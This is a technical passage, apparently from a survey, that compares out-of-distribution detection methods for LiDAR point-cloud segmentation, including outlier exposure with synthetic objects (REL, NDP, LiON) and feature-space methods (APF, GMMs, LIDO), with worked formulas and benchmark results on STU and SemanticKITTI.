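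Mosco and colleagues also ran both networks on scans with synthetic objects, which they built from SemanticKITTI, SemanticPOSS and nuScenes. Each dataset has one version with at most one object per scan and another with up to four, so the two networks give 12 comparisons between the ensemble and MaxLogit. The ensemble has the higher AP in 10 of them and the lower FPR95 in 11. But with MinkowskiNet the differences are often small, and on the nuScenes scans with up to four objects, MaxLogit does better on both metrics, with an AP of 12.1% against 11.3% and an FPR95 of 38.7% against 44.4%. MaxLogit can therefore beat an ensemble on LiDAR too, at least with synthetic objects.

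These scans also support the suspicion about mask networks. On the SemanticKITTI scans with at most one object, MaxLogit has a worse FPR95 with Mask4Former-3D than with MinkowskiNet (99.6% against 52.3%) but a better AP (4.8% against 2.5%). One would expect this if masks push some objects to the top of the ranking and others to the very bottom. Some of the apparent difference between camera and LiDAR may therefore be a difference between network designs.

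Monte Carlo dropout improves most from the change of network. It ranks last with Mask4Former-3D, with an AUROC of 65.8% on STU, and second with MinkowskiNet, with 92.0%. Mosco and colleagues put the dropout in the backbone, the part of the network that computes each point's features, and used 10 passes instead of 50. In Nekrasov and colleagues' version, only the decoder changes between passes, so all 50 start from the same features. If an unknown object's features already resemble a vehicle's, all 50 predictions may be similar. Dropout's last place in the STU test table is therefore weak evidence against the method in general.

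MinkowskiNet is not a fair test of RbA, because it has no masks that could leave a point uncovered. On the nuScenes scans with at most one object, RbA's AUROC with this network is 11%, far below the 50% of random guessing, and reversing the score would give 89%. This may be because ordinary logits replace the mask scores $L_c(x)$. A known point typically has one strongly positive logit and many strongly negative ones. With the 16 classes of nuScenes, tanh turns these into one value near +1 and 15 near −1, so the RbA score is about +14. A point with flat logits near zero gets a score near zero and therefore looks more familiar than the known point.

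Neither set of tests includes plain energy or the entropy of a single unmodified network. Li and colleagues, who developed the neural distribution prior, used the plain energy formula on STU's validation scans, but their network had also trained on invented unknown objects. Their method's AP was 56.9%, about eight times that of the ensemble. Changing the network's training made far more difference than any choice among the scores above.

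## Can a network learn from invented unknown objects?

The LiDAR network that reached 56.9% with plain energy had trained on invented unknown objects, a technique called outlier exposure. Nobody can collect examples of everything that might end up on a road, so developers use stand-ins, called auxiliary outliers, and train the network to give them high OOD scores. They hope the network will also give high scores to real objects that look like neither the stand-ins nor the known classes.

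A common version adds two penalties to the usual training for known classes. Li and colleagues, in their paper on relative energy, give the formula for free energy E:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

Suppose the margin is −12 for known points and −6 for auxiliary outliers. A known point with an energy of −8 is 4 above its margin and receives a penalty of 16, while an auxiliary outlier with an energy of −9 is 3 below its margin and receives a penalty of 9. These penalties control the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not constrain. They also give the network some information about unknown data, which the learnability theorems assume it doesn't have. That information is useful only to the extent that the auxiliary outliers resemble real unknown objects.

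### Pasting objects into photographs

Camera researchers often cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and paste them into street scenes from Cityscapes. A suitcase may lie in the middle of the road, and training raises the score of its pixels. Because the pasted pixels replace the original ones, the suitcase hides the road behind it as a real one would.

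Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, write that camera methods work significantly better with such outliers, but that retraining the network on them disturbs the features it uses for known classes. Their own method, UEM (unknown estimation module), avoids this with two stages of training. The first trains an ordinary segmentation network on top of DINOv2, a large image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. The second freezes all of that and trains only a small added module on scenes with pasted objects. For each pixel, the module estimates how well the features fit the outliers, $\tilde p_{\text{out}}$, and how well they fit known content in general, $\tilde p_{\text{in}}$. The score combines both with the largest logit of the frozen network:

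$$S_{\mathrm{UEM}}(x) = \log \tilde p_{\text{out}}(x) - \log \tilde p_{\text{in}}(x) - \max_c z_c(x)$$

If a road pixel and a chair pixel both have a largest logit of 9, MaxLogit can't separate them. If the module's two log terms are −2 and 2 for the road pixel, that pixel's score is −13. If they are 3 and −3 for the chair pixel, its score is −3, so the chair now looks less familiar than the road.

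The comparison with a second distribution matters because a model of known data alone can be misleading. Nayal and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models assigned higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to their own training images. UEM beat the previous best camera method by 5.74 points of AP. Because the network was frozen, its accuracy on known classes did not change.

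The evidence from STU's cameras is weaker. UNO, which trains with auxiliary outliers, did not have a higher AP than RbA trained without them, but its FPR95 was lower (62% versus 75%). When Li and colleagues ran UEM on STU's LiDAR scans, its AP on the validation set was 6.8%, about the same as the deep ensemble's.

### What goes wrong when you paste into a scan

Copying an object from one scan to another preserves its points, but the number of points should fall with distance. If a program moves a box from 10 m to 20 m without removing any points, the box will be four times as dense as it should be.

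The box also casts no shadow, because adding points to a scan does not remove the ones behind them. The pulses seem to pass through the box and hit the road. The borders can be wrong too, for example if the cut-out includes a strip of the pavement it originally stood on or lacks points along an edge. A network can learn to recognise these flaws instead of unfamiliar shapes. It would then do well on pasted objects in training but poorly on real ones, which lack these flaws.

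### Void points and resized cars

Void points avoid the problem because they are real sensor measurements. Nekrasov and colleagues built a void classifier by training Mask4Former-3D with one extra class for the unlabelled objects in the training scans, such as benches and bins. Its AP on STU's validation scans was only 2.6%, well below the deep ensemble's, so realistic points evidently don't make up for a lack of variety.

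REAL, which Cen and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes new objects by enlarging or shrinking known ones in the scan, such as cars. According to *PDF* (2024), which presents a later method for 3D scans, REAL adds several extra classifiers to the network and uses the resized objects to train them to predict the probability of "unknown".

REAL also has a calibration loss for known points. If y is the correct class and $z_u$ the logit for "unknown", the loss is

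$$-\log \frac{e^{z_u}}{\sum_{k \ne y} e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum includes "unknown" but leaves out the correct class. This trains the network to make "unknown" the runner-up for every known point. The idea is that if an object fits no known class well, "unknown" is next in line.

In *LiON*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise both parts. A car shrunk to half its size keeps all its points on a quarter of the surface area, so the network may learn that unusual point density means "unknown". Making "unknown" the runner-up can also leave it with a substantial probability. If a car point has a logit of 8 for "car" and 6 for "unknown", and the other classes are negligible, the probability of "unknown" is 12%. When Xu and colleagues removed the calibration loss, REAL's AP on SemanticKITTI rose from 20.0% to 26.7%. The probability of "unknown" fell below 10% for an additional 9.8 million known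 points, but also for an additional 1.7 million unknown points.

### ShapeNet models and a price for abstaining

LiON, the method of Xu and colleagues, adds objects from ShapeNet, a library of 220,000 digital 3D models in 3,135 categories. The number of objects per scan is random, with an average of six. For each object, the program does the following:

1. Load a random model.
2. Move it a random distance away from the sensor.
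3. Rotate it to a random direction around the sensor, and skip it if it ends up outside the scanned area.
4. Enlarge it by a random factor between 1 and 7, since ShapeNet models tend to be small.
5. Set it on the ground.
6. Find the scan points that lie in almost the same direction from the sensor as a point on the model, and change their distance to the model's.

The last step solves the density and shadow problems together by moving existing points forward along their beams instead of adding new ones. The object gets about as many points as the sensor would have measured, and the surface behind it loses those points. Mosco and colleagues get a similar result for their synthetic test objects by projecting the scan and the object onto a range image and back. They also adjust the object's intensity to the scan's average and add a little random noise.

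LiON has one extra output for abstaining, with a probability $p_o$, and computes a penalty α for each point, which is the same quantity as free energy at a temperature of 1. The loss for a known point with correct class y is

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_o}{\alpha^2}\right)$$

so abstaining earns partial credit. Training pushes α below −12 for known points and above −6 for invented ones. If the network gives "abstain" a probability of 50%, this adds 0.003 to the sum at α = −12 and 0.014 at α = −6. Abstaining is therefore worth four times as much on a point that looks unfamiliar.

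With "other vehicle" as the unknown class on SemanticKITTI, LiON's AP was 44.7%, compared with 20.1% for REAL. Mean IoU over the known classes fell only from 58.0% to 57.6%. The resized objects were evidently useful despite their unrealistic density, and they contributed more than the ShapeNet objects. Before a final refinement of the penalty, LiON had an AP of 43.7% with both kinds of invented object, 41.8% with resized objects alone and 29.1% with ShapeNet objects alone.

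Xu and colleagues discuss the result in terms of outliers near to and far from the known classes. A simpler explanation is that "other vehicle" looks much like a car of the wrong size. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) notes that REAL was also set up with "other vehicle" as its unknown class, so its invented objects had an advantage in this test.

### Lifting patches of road

Li and colleagues build auxiliary outliers from the road itself, which avoids a library of models. Their first program, Point Raise, comes from the 2025 paper on relative energy and works as follows:

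1. Pick a random road point.
2. Draw a radius between 0.25 and 0.75 m and collect all points within it.
3. Pull the far side of the patch towards the sensor. A point at distance d keeps its direction, but the program multiplies its horizontal coordinates by $e^{-a(d-d_{\min})}$.
4. Raise each point by its own random height between 0.25 and 0.75 m.
5. Label all of these points "unknown".

The constant in step 3 is

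$$a = \frac{\log(d_{\max}/d_{\min})}{\gamma\,(d_{\max}-d_{\min})}$$

where $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the distances of the nearest and farthest points, and γ controls how strongly the patch contracts. For a patch between 9.5 and 10.5 m away, γ = 1 moves the farthest point to 9.5 m, which turns the patch into something like an upright panel. The standard setting, γ = 2, moves it to about 10 m and halves the depth of the patch. Without step 3, the patch would be a flat slab hovering over the road.

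The second program, Perlin Raise, comes from the 2026 paper on the neural distribution prior. It uses Perlin noise, a smoothly varying random pattern that computer artists use to draw hills or clouds.

1. Pick a random road point and collect the points within a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 m.
2. Lay a Perlin pattern over the patch, which gives each point a noise value.
3. Keep the 30% of points with the highest values.
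4. Rescale their values to a gain g between 0 and 1, and raise each point by 0.4 m times g.
5. Group the raised points by how close together they are, and label the largest group "unknown".

A point halfway up the noise range rises by 20 cm. Neighbouring points have similar noise values and rise by similar amounts, so they form a smooth mound. Point Raise instead produces a scattered cluster that starts 25 cm above the road.

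Neither program removes the road points that an invented object would hide from the sensor. If the sensor is on a roof 2 m above the road, an object half a metre high and 10 m away would hide the road behind it out to about 13 m. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Perlin Raise doesn't model such shadows.

The lifted patches also keep the number of points they had as road, which the beams hit at a shallow angle. With STU's sensor at 1,024 measurements per turn, a patch one metre across has about five points at 20 m. An upright panel one metre wide and half a metre high would have about 33 at that distance. Both programs therefore make objects far too sparse at long range, and a network could learn to use this sparsity as a shortcut, much as with resized cars.

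### Relative energy is a log-odds

Relative Energy Learning (REL), the method that Li and colleagues published with Point Raise, adds a small branch of three layers to Mask4Former-3D. For each point, the branch outputs 2K logits, one for each of the K known classes ($y^+$) and K more for unknown content ($y^-$). The score compares the two groups:

$$\Delta E(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{i \in y^-} e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{i \in y^+} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

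Softmax over all 2K logits would divide each exponential by the same total. That total cancels in the fraction, which leaves

$$\Delta E(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{unknown}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

where each probability is the sum over its group. The score is thus the logarithm of the odds that the point is unknown.

Suppose there are three known classes, and a point on a sofa has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for them and 5, 3 and 1 for the unknown group. The exponentials add up to 64.7 and 171.2, so the odds of "unknown" are 2.6 to 1, which gives a probability of 73% and a relative energy of 0.97. A road point with known logits of 1, 0 and 8 and unknown logits of −1, 0 and −2 has a probability of 0.05% and a relative energy of −7.6. Relative energy doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to all six changes neither point's score, whereas plain energy would drop by 10.

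Training uses binary cross-entropy. Each known point adds $-\log p_{\text{known}}$ to the loss, and each invented point adds $-\log p_{\text{unknown}}$ times 100, because invented points are rare. There are no energy margins to tune. When both methods used outliers from Point Raise, REL had an AP of 10.7% and an FPR95 of 9.6% on STU's validation scans, compared with 5.3% and 20.7% for the two-margin loss at the start of this section.

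### A learned weight and a gentler use of void points

The neural distribution prior (NDP) of Li and colleagues keeps the two groups of logits but changes the score to what they call extended energy:

$$S_{\mathrm{EE}}(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{i \in y^+ \cup\, y^-} e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{i \in y^+} e^{f_i(x)}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta E(x)}\right)$$

Splitting the upper sum into its two groups gives the second form. The sofa point now scores 1.29 and the road point 0.0005. Extended energy always rises with relative energy, so for the same logits the two scores rank all points in the same order. Unlike relative energy, extended energy is never negative, so multiplying it by a weight above 1 always makes a point look less familiar.

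NDP learns such a weight for each point in four steps:

1. A linear layer compresses the point's logits into a list of 16 numbers.
2. An attention step compares this list with each row of a learned table, whose rows are meant to capture typical patterns of output for the classes.
3. The step returns a mixture of the table's rows in which the best-matching rows count most.
4. A last layer turns the list and the mixture into a single number, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and adds 1.

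If the weight is 1, the score stays the same, and if it is 5, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.5. The weight is meant to correct for class imbalance, since an uncertain output may be normal for a bicycle but unusual for a wall. Like the simpler scores, the weight depends only on the logits, so training with the invented objects must first make the network give a chair and a van different logits.

NDP trains the weighted score to be low on known points and high on the mounds from Perlin Raise. (The paper's formula has the opposite signs, which is probably a misprint because a high score is supposed to mean "unknown".) NDP adds a trainable constant b to the score before converting it to a probability. Without b, the probability could not fall below 50%, because the score is never negative. Invented points count 10,000 times as much as known ones.

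Void points get a separate, milder loss, which Li and colleagues call soft outlier exposure:

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.9 - \sigma(S(x)+b)\big)$$

Here σ converts the score into a probability. The loss for a void point is zero once its probability of being unknown reaches 90%, and it never exceeds 0.9. With the usual logarithmic loss, a void point at 1% would have a loss of 4.6, and the loss would keep growing as the probability fell.

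### Where the gain comes from

Both papers test what happens on STU's validation scans when parts of the training are missing or different.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL with unlabelled points instead of Point Raise | 90.20% | 38.31% | 1.52% |
| REL with Point Raise | 97.85% | 9.60% | 10.68% |
| NDP, void points alone | 94.54% | 22.51% | 2.09% |
| NDP, void points and mounds both as certain outliers | 98.47% | 8.28% | 11.03% |
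| NDP without the learned weight | 99.18% | 3.02% | 58.69% |
| NDP without the soft-label loss | 99.32% | 1.92% | 67.10% |
| NDP in full | 99.53% | 1.43% | 74.24% |

Most of the gain comes from the choice of invented objects. Training with mounds of lifted road alone gives seven times the AP of training with void points alone in REL, and 32 times in NDP. The learned weight raises AP by at most 15.6 points. The increase may be only 8.4 points, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the run without the weight also lacked the soft-label loss. With plain energy instead of extended energy, the weight raised AP from 56.9% to 66.5%.

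A fixed correction based on class frequency lowered AP from 56.9% to 23.9%, so it matters that the weight is learned. But the paper doesn't break down false alarms by class, so the results show that the weight helps, but not that it helps by correcting class imbalance.

Treating void points as definite outliers along with the mounds gives an AP of 11.0%, compared with 67.1% for mounds alone. The drop probably occurs because the network also gives high scores to known things, such as poles and signs, that resemble unlabelled bins and benches. High scores on the bins and benches themselves can't directly lower the AP, since STU's evaluation ignores unlabelled objects.

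With the milder loss, the same void points become an advantage. The shape of the loss probably explains this better than its target of 0.9, since AP is still 73.1% with a target of 1. For a void point with a 1% probability of being unknown, the logarithmic loss pushes the score upward about 100 times as hard as the milder one does. The milder loss therefore has little effect on void points that the network rates as very unlikely to be unknown. The weighting may contribute too, if void points in the mixed run also counted 10,000 times.

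The largest gap in the table, between REL's AP of 10.7% and the 58.7% of NDP without the learned weight, remains unexplained. The two rank points by equivalent scores, so the difference must come from training. NDP's smooth mounds may resemble real surfaces more than REL's points scattered at random heights do. But the weight on invented points also rose from 100 in REL to 10,000 in NDP, REL trained for 30 passes over the data and NDP for at most 10, and NDP may have used void points as well. The NDP paper doesn't report a run with Point Raise in place of Perlin Raise, which would be the obvious test of whether the mounds made the difference.

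### The cost to known classes

A network trained to be uncertain about more objects may get worse at recognising familiar ones. The table gives panoptic quality on known classes before any threshold changes labels to "unknown".

| Network | STU | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Mask4Former-3D, known classes only | 52.73 | 60.72 |
| NDP | 52.37 | 59.38 |
| REL | 48.98 | 59.09 |
| Void classifier | 26.96 | 47.97 |

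The void classifier lowers the scores for known classes by far the most. On STU, its score drops from 81 to 24 for cars and from 81 to 43 for people. It adds "void" to the classes the main network predicts, whereas REL and NDP compute the OOD score in a separate branch and train the segmentation branch as usual.

REL's drop on STU comes almost entirely from bicycles, whose score falls from 48 to zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on STU, which has very few bicycles, so the invented objects may have contributed little. They also trained only the new branch and froze the rest of the network, which leaves the known classes unaffected, but AP was then 4.0% instead of 10.7%.

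On STU, NDP's scores for individual classes change more than its average does. Road falls from 71 to 40, but terrain rises from 31 to 65 and offsets this. The drop on road is worrying because the method turns pieces of road into "unknown". However, the road score on SemanticKITTI hardly changes, from 93.2 to 92.9, and the STU figures come from a single sequence. Panoptic quality also counts a segment as matched only if its IoU exceeds 50%, so a modest error that recurs in many scans can lower the score a lot.

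On SemanticKITTI, nearly all of NDP's drop in performance comes from the motorcyclist class, where its score falls from 25 to zero. REL also scores zero on that class. This barely changes the average over 19 classes, but a car has to recognise motorcyclists.

### Are lifted patches too much like the test objects?

Point Raise and Perlin Raise produce lumps on the road less than a metre high, which match most objects in STU in size and position. The networks may have learned only to flag bumps in the road. Such a detector would still be useful for finding debris, and would resemble a more selective form of ground removal. But it might miss an unfamiliar object on the sidewalk, and its score on STU would overstate how well it detects unknown objects in general.

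LiON's results lend some support to this worry. When the unknown class was another kind of vehicle, resized cars were more useful than thousands of kinds of ShapeNet object, so resemblance to the test objects can matter more than variety. The size of NDP's gain also depends on the test. Its AP is 37 times MaxLogit's on STU's validation scans, but only 1.3 times as high (70.1% against 53.9%) on SemanticKITTI with "other structure" and "other object" as the unknown classes. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the limited variety of those classes, which makes them easy for older methods too. MaxLogit's high AP there leaves less room for improvement in any case.

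The same test also provides the best evidence against the worry. REL trains only on lifted road, never on void points, yet it raised AP on these two classes to 67.3% and cut FPR95 from 47.6% to 18.7%. Many of the objects in these classes, such as billboards, bins and potted plants, stand beside the road and look nothing like a raised patch of asphalt. NDP's result is less informative because its soft-label loss uses void points. In SemanticKITTI these normally include the same categories, and the paper doesn't say whether this experiment left them out.

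STU's objects also differ from the mounds in shape. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, they include ladders, umbrellas, brooms and swimming noodles. They resemble lifted patches mainly in size and position, so a network that had memorised the shape of the mounds would probably not reach an AP of 74%.

Mosco and colleagues built two versions of their synthetic scans, one with objects only on the road and one with objects on sidewalks and in parking areas as well. These scans could be used to separate the effect of an object's position from that of its shape. If a detector trained on lifted road found objects equally well on all of these surfaces, it would have learned to do more than look for bumps in the road.

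## Can a detector model only what is known?

A detector can model where the known classes lie in the network's feature space and flag points that fall outside those regions, without training on invented unknown objects.

### A confident label far from every class

Suppose a network describes each LiDAR point with two features, so the points can be plotted on a plane. Car points cluster around (3, 0) and road points around (−3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The classifier uses the first feature as the logit for "car" and its negative as the logit for "road".

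| Point | Features | Probability of "car" | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car point | (3, 0) | 99.8% | 0 |
| Sofa | (3, 8) | 99.8% | 8 |
| Spot where a tyre meets the road | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |

The classifier does not use the second feature, so it assigns the sofa exactly the same confidence as a real car. Distance from the centre of the car points separates the two. If the car points follow a Gaussian distribution, only about one in 90 lies more than 3 units from the centre, and practically none lies 8 units away.

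Real networks have dozens of features, and some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

$$D_c^2(x) = (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here f(x) is the point's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class c, and Σ measures how much the features vary within a class. A deviation counts more in a direction where known points vary little. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class.

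Three LiDAR methods build on the idea of mapping the known classes, but none of them uses this plain distance as its score.

### Unknown objects in the middle of the map

When Li and Dong (2023) wrote *Open-set Semantic Segmentation for Point Clouds via Adversarial Prototype Framework*, they knew of only one earlier method for open-set segmentation of point clouds, REAL. Their adversarial prototype framework (APF) learns a prototype, or typical list of features, for each known class and labels each point by the closest prototype.

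APF then adds a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator turns random noise into lists of features, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. APF keeps the less realistic generated features and pushes them towards positions equally far from all prototypes. It therefore does train on artificial outliers, but it generates them as features rather than as objects.

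The score adds up the squared distances from a point to all C prototypes, and a small total means "unknown". That may seem backwards. Li and Dong rely on an earlier finding from camera images that the features of unknown objects tend to gather in the middle of feature space. A little algebra shows how much depends on this:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{C} \lVert f - P_j \rVert^2 = C\,\lVert f - \bar P \rVert^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{C} \lVert P_j - \bar P \rVert^2$$

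The last sum is the same for every point, so the score depends only on the distance to the average prototype $\bar P$. With the class centres above as prototypes, the total is 18 for the spot under the tyre, 36 for the typical car point and 164 for the sofa, so APF would rate the sofa as the most familiar of the three.

The assumption seems to hold often enough to be useful. With "other vehicle" as the unknown class on SemanticKITTI, APF had an AP of 36.1%, compared with 20.8% for REAL and 7.6% for MaxLogit. APF's mean IoU on the known classes was 57.3%, compared with 58.0% for the unmodified network. On indoor scans with windows and sofas as the unknown classes, prototypes alone gave an AP of 23.4%, slightly below REAL's 25.4%. The full method reached 31.6%, so the invented features account for APF's lead there.

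Later work has outperformed APF. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an AP of 50.6% on the same SemanticKITTI test in *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data*. Their network, DOSS, also looks for unknown objects in the middle of the feature space. One of its losses pushes the features of known classes away from the origin and pulls those of all other voxels towards it. On nuScenes, adding this loss raised AP from 17.0% to 49.7%, and two further losses raised it only to 51.8%. Deng and colleagues write that the held-out classes were not used in training, but they don't specify which voxels the loss pulled inward. These were most likely void points, in which case DOSS does not model only what is known.

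### Ambiguous points and unfamiliar points

A network may be uncertain about a point because its training did not determine how to classify it, which researchers call epistemic or model uncertainty. It may also be uncertain because the point is itself ambiguous, as on the border between road and sidewalk. This is aleatoric or data uncertainty, and more training scans would not remove it. An OOD score should respond to model uncertainty, but the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction includes both kinds.

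Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions separates them:

$$\underbrace{H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}\right]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left[p^{(m)}\right]}_{\text{data}} = \text{model uncertainty}$$

When three networks confidently label a chair in three different ways, as in the earlier ensemble example, the total uncertainty is 1.10 and the data part is 0.11, which leaves 0.99 for the model part. If all three networks give a point on the kerb 50% "road" and 50% "sidewalk", the total and the data part are both 0.69. Using the difference as the OOD score gives the kerb zero, whereas plain entropy would give it a fairly high score.

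Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, argue that this subtraction breaks down for unknown objects, because ambiguity between known classes means nothing for an object that belongs to none of them. They look for model uncertainty in a description of the feature space instead:

1. A network called SalsaNext processes the scan as a range image and computes 32 features for each pixel.
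2. Two Gaussian clouds describe each class, with a mean and a variance for every feature. This is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM).
3. The method treats these means and variances as uncertain and estimates a probability distribution for each of them from the training data. This second layer of distributions makes the model "hierarchical".
4. For a new scan, it draws 20 sets of means and variances. Each set votes for the class whose clouds are densest at the pixel's features.
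5. The majority decides the label, and the entropy of the votes is the OOD score.

If all 20 votes agree, the score is zero. If they split 10 to 10, it is 0.69.

The tests use SemanticKITTI's outlier class, which includes bins, placards and animals that also appear, unlabelled, in the training scans. Every method in the table uses SalsaNext. (ODIN is a refinement of the maximum softmax probability that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input.)

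| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.41% | 76.00% | 10.90% | 56.37% |
| ODIN | 73.74% | 75.54% | 12.45% | 56.37% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.64% | 75.92% | 13.65% | 57.15% |
| Deep ensemble | 73.03% | 76.48% | 16.14% | 57.17% |
| Gaussian mixtures, fixed | 87.62% | 48.84% | 26.14% | 57.60% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 20 samples | 91.06% | 40.14% | 37.67% | 57.71% |

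Separating the two uncertainties, which Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner credit for the result, can explain only part of it. FPR95 falls 36 points below the ensemble's, and the fixed mixtures, which use ordinary entropy and don't separate the uncertainties, account for 28 of those points. Most of the drop in false alarms therefore comes from describing the classes with Gaussians. About half of the gain in AP also comes from the fixed mixtures.

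Counting votes also doesn't remove all ambiguity. If two classes have almost equal density at a pixel, tiny changes in the means and variances can flip the vote and give an ordinary kerb a high score. This may be one reason for the false alarms the paper reports on fences, poles and bicyclists.

The detector can also make the opposite error and miss an unknown object. In the two-feature example, all 20 samples would label the sofa "car" unless the variance drawn for cars was more than a third too low. The sofa's score would then be zero, because the votes only compare classes and don't reflect that the density is tiny for all of them. The sampled variances affect points far from every class more than points near a centre, which is presumably why unknown objects split the vote more often in practice.

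The paper's example pictures highlight the 5% of pixels with the highest scores. A full range image has 65,536 pixels, so this rule would flag about 3,300 of them in every scan, even those with no unknown objects. The figures in the table don't depend on this rule.

### How LIDO scores a point

LIDO, by Mosco and colleagues, trains only on known classes and leaves out void points. A shared backbone computes features for each point, and two linear layers, called heads, each turn those features into one number per known class.

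The semantic head assigns the labels. During each pass over the training data, LIDO collects the points that this head labels correctly and averages their features into one prototype per class, giving more weight to points with a large top value. In the next pass, a loss pulls the features of every point in a class towards the direction of that class's prototype. The loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

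The contrastive head spreads the classes apart. For each class c, LIDO averages this head's features to get $\bar f_c$, then applies a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log \frac{\exp(\langle \bar f_c, P_c \rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} \exp(\langle \bar f_c, P_i \rangle/\tau)}$$

where $P_c$ is the prototype from the previous pass and τ is 0.1. With two classes, an average that has a similarity of 0.9 to its own prototype and 0.8 to the other gives a fraction of 73%. If the second similarity falls to 0.5, the fraction rises to 98% and the loss nearly vanishes.

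The paper prints $P_c$ instead of $P_i$ in the denominator, which is almost certainly a misprint. With $P_c$, every term of the sum in the denominator would equal the numerator, so the fraction would always be 1/C and the loss would be a constant that cannot train anything. But adding the loss clearly changes LIDO's results, and Deng and colleagues give the same kind of loss with the expected index.

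Another loss, called objectosphere, penalises each known point by $\max(0,\, r - \lVert f' \rVert^2)$, where $f'$ is the point's feature from the contrastive head and r = 5. This pushes the features of known classes away from the origin until their squared length reaches r. The original version for camera images also pulls the features of void regions towards the origin, but LIDO omits this part.

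The final score combines both heads:

$$S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(s_{\cos}\, s_{\text{ent}} + \max\big(0,\; 1 - \lVert f' \rVert^2 / r\big)\Big)$$

Here $s_{\cos}$ is 1 minus the similarity to the closest prototype, and $s_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. LIDO also rescales their product by its maximum.

Suppose both heads place the sofa at (3, 8). Its direction is far from that of the cars, so $s_{\cos}$ is 0.65, but the classifier is so certain that the entropy is only 0.03, and the product of the two is about 0.02. The squared length is 73, far above 5, so the second part is zero. LIDO would therefore give this sofa a very low score. If the heads placed it at (0.5, 0.5), it would score about 0.57 before rescaling. Like APF, LIDO can find an unknown object near the middle but may miss one far from it.

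### What each part of LIDO adds

Mosco and colleagues trained LIDO on SemanticKITTI and switched its parts on one at a time, with these results on STU's validation scans:

| Losses in training | Score | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | MaxLogit | 43.49% | 0.97% |
| + prototype | MaxLogit | 26.60% | 1.05% |
| + prototype | Cosine | 24.84% | 1.89% |
| + prototype, contrastive | Cosine | 34.91% | 4.86% |
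| + prototype, contrastive | Cosine × entropy | 26.71% | 12.88% |
| All | Cosine × entropy | 36.57% | 14.82% |
| All | Length | 100.0% | 16.67% |
| All | Combined | 34.86% | 27.53% |

The combined score has more than one and a half times the AP of either head alone, so the two heads must make different mistakes. But a version with only the prototype loss has the lowest FPR95. The full method flags ten percentage points more of the known points as unknown than this version does, so the added parts mostly improve the top of the ranking.

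Mosco and colleagues take the low AP and low FPR95 of the early versions as a sign that most scores are close to zero. But both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so scores close to zero can't be the reason. More likely, most unknown points rank fairly high in these versions, but below a small share of the known points that still far outnumbers the unknown ones.

LIDO also makes far fewer false detections at the object level than a deep ensemble with the same backbone, MinkowskiNet. On the same validation scans, the ensemble finds 40% of the unknown objects and LIDO finds 32%. The published recall and recognition quality imply that the ensemble reports about 38 false objects for each real one, while LIDO reports about 0.9.

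Mosco and colleagues did need unknown objects to choose one of LIDO's settings, r. They tried values from 1 to 5 on STU's validation scans, and AP rose from 18.9% to 27.5%. Nearly all of that gain came between 1 and 2, so the exact value matters little above 2. But the 27.5% was measured on the same scans they used to choose r, and AP on the test set is 15.0%.

### Where the ensemble wins

The results differ on Mosco and colleagues' own scans with synthetic objects (at most one per scan in the "single" versions, up to four in the "multi" versions).

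| AP on | LIDO | Ensemble of Mask4Former-3D | MaxLogit on MinkowskiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI-OoD, single | 10.6% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD, multi | 9.4% | 12.0% | 3.9% |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD, single | 4.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| SemanticPOSS-OoD, multi | 5.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| nuScenes-OoD, single | 6.8% | 18.3% | 8.1% |
| nuScenes-OoD, multi | 10.5% | 23.9% | 12.1% |

On nuScenes-OoD the ensemble has more than twice LIDO's AP, though it needs far more memory and computing time, as Mosco and colleagues point out. MaxLogit on LIDO's own backbone also beats LIDO there, and it needs no extra memory or computing time. LIDO's additional losses appear to have made detection slightly worse on this dataset.

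LIDO also segments the known classes less accurately than a standard network. Its mean IoU on the single-object nuScenes scans is 60.61%, compared with 72.75% for the standard network. Cars and pedestrians lose less than three percentage points, but motorcycles fall from 82% to 51%, traffic cones from 60% to 26% and construction vehicles from 41% to 16%. As with bicycles, Mosco and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of LiDAR points. This may also explain the damage to detection. If LIDO locates the motorcycle region poorly in feature space, ordinary motorcycles will fall outside it and cause false alarms.

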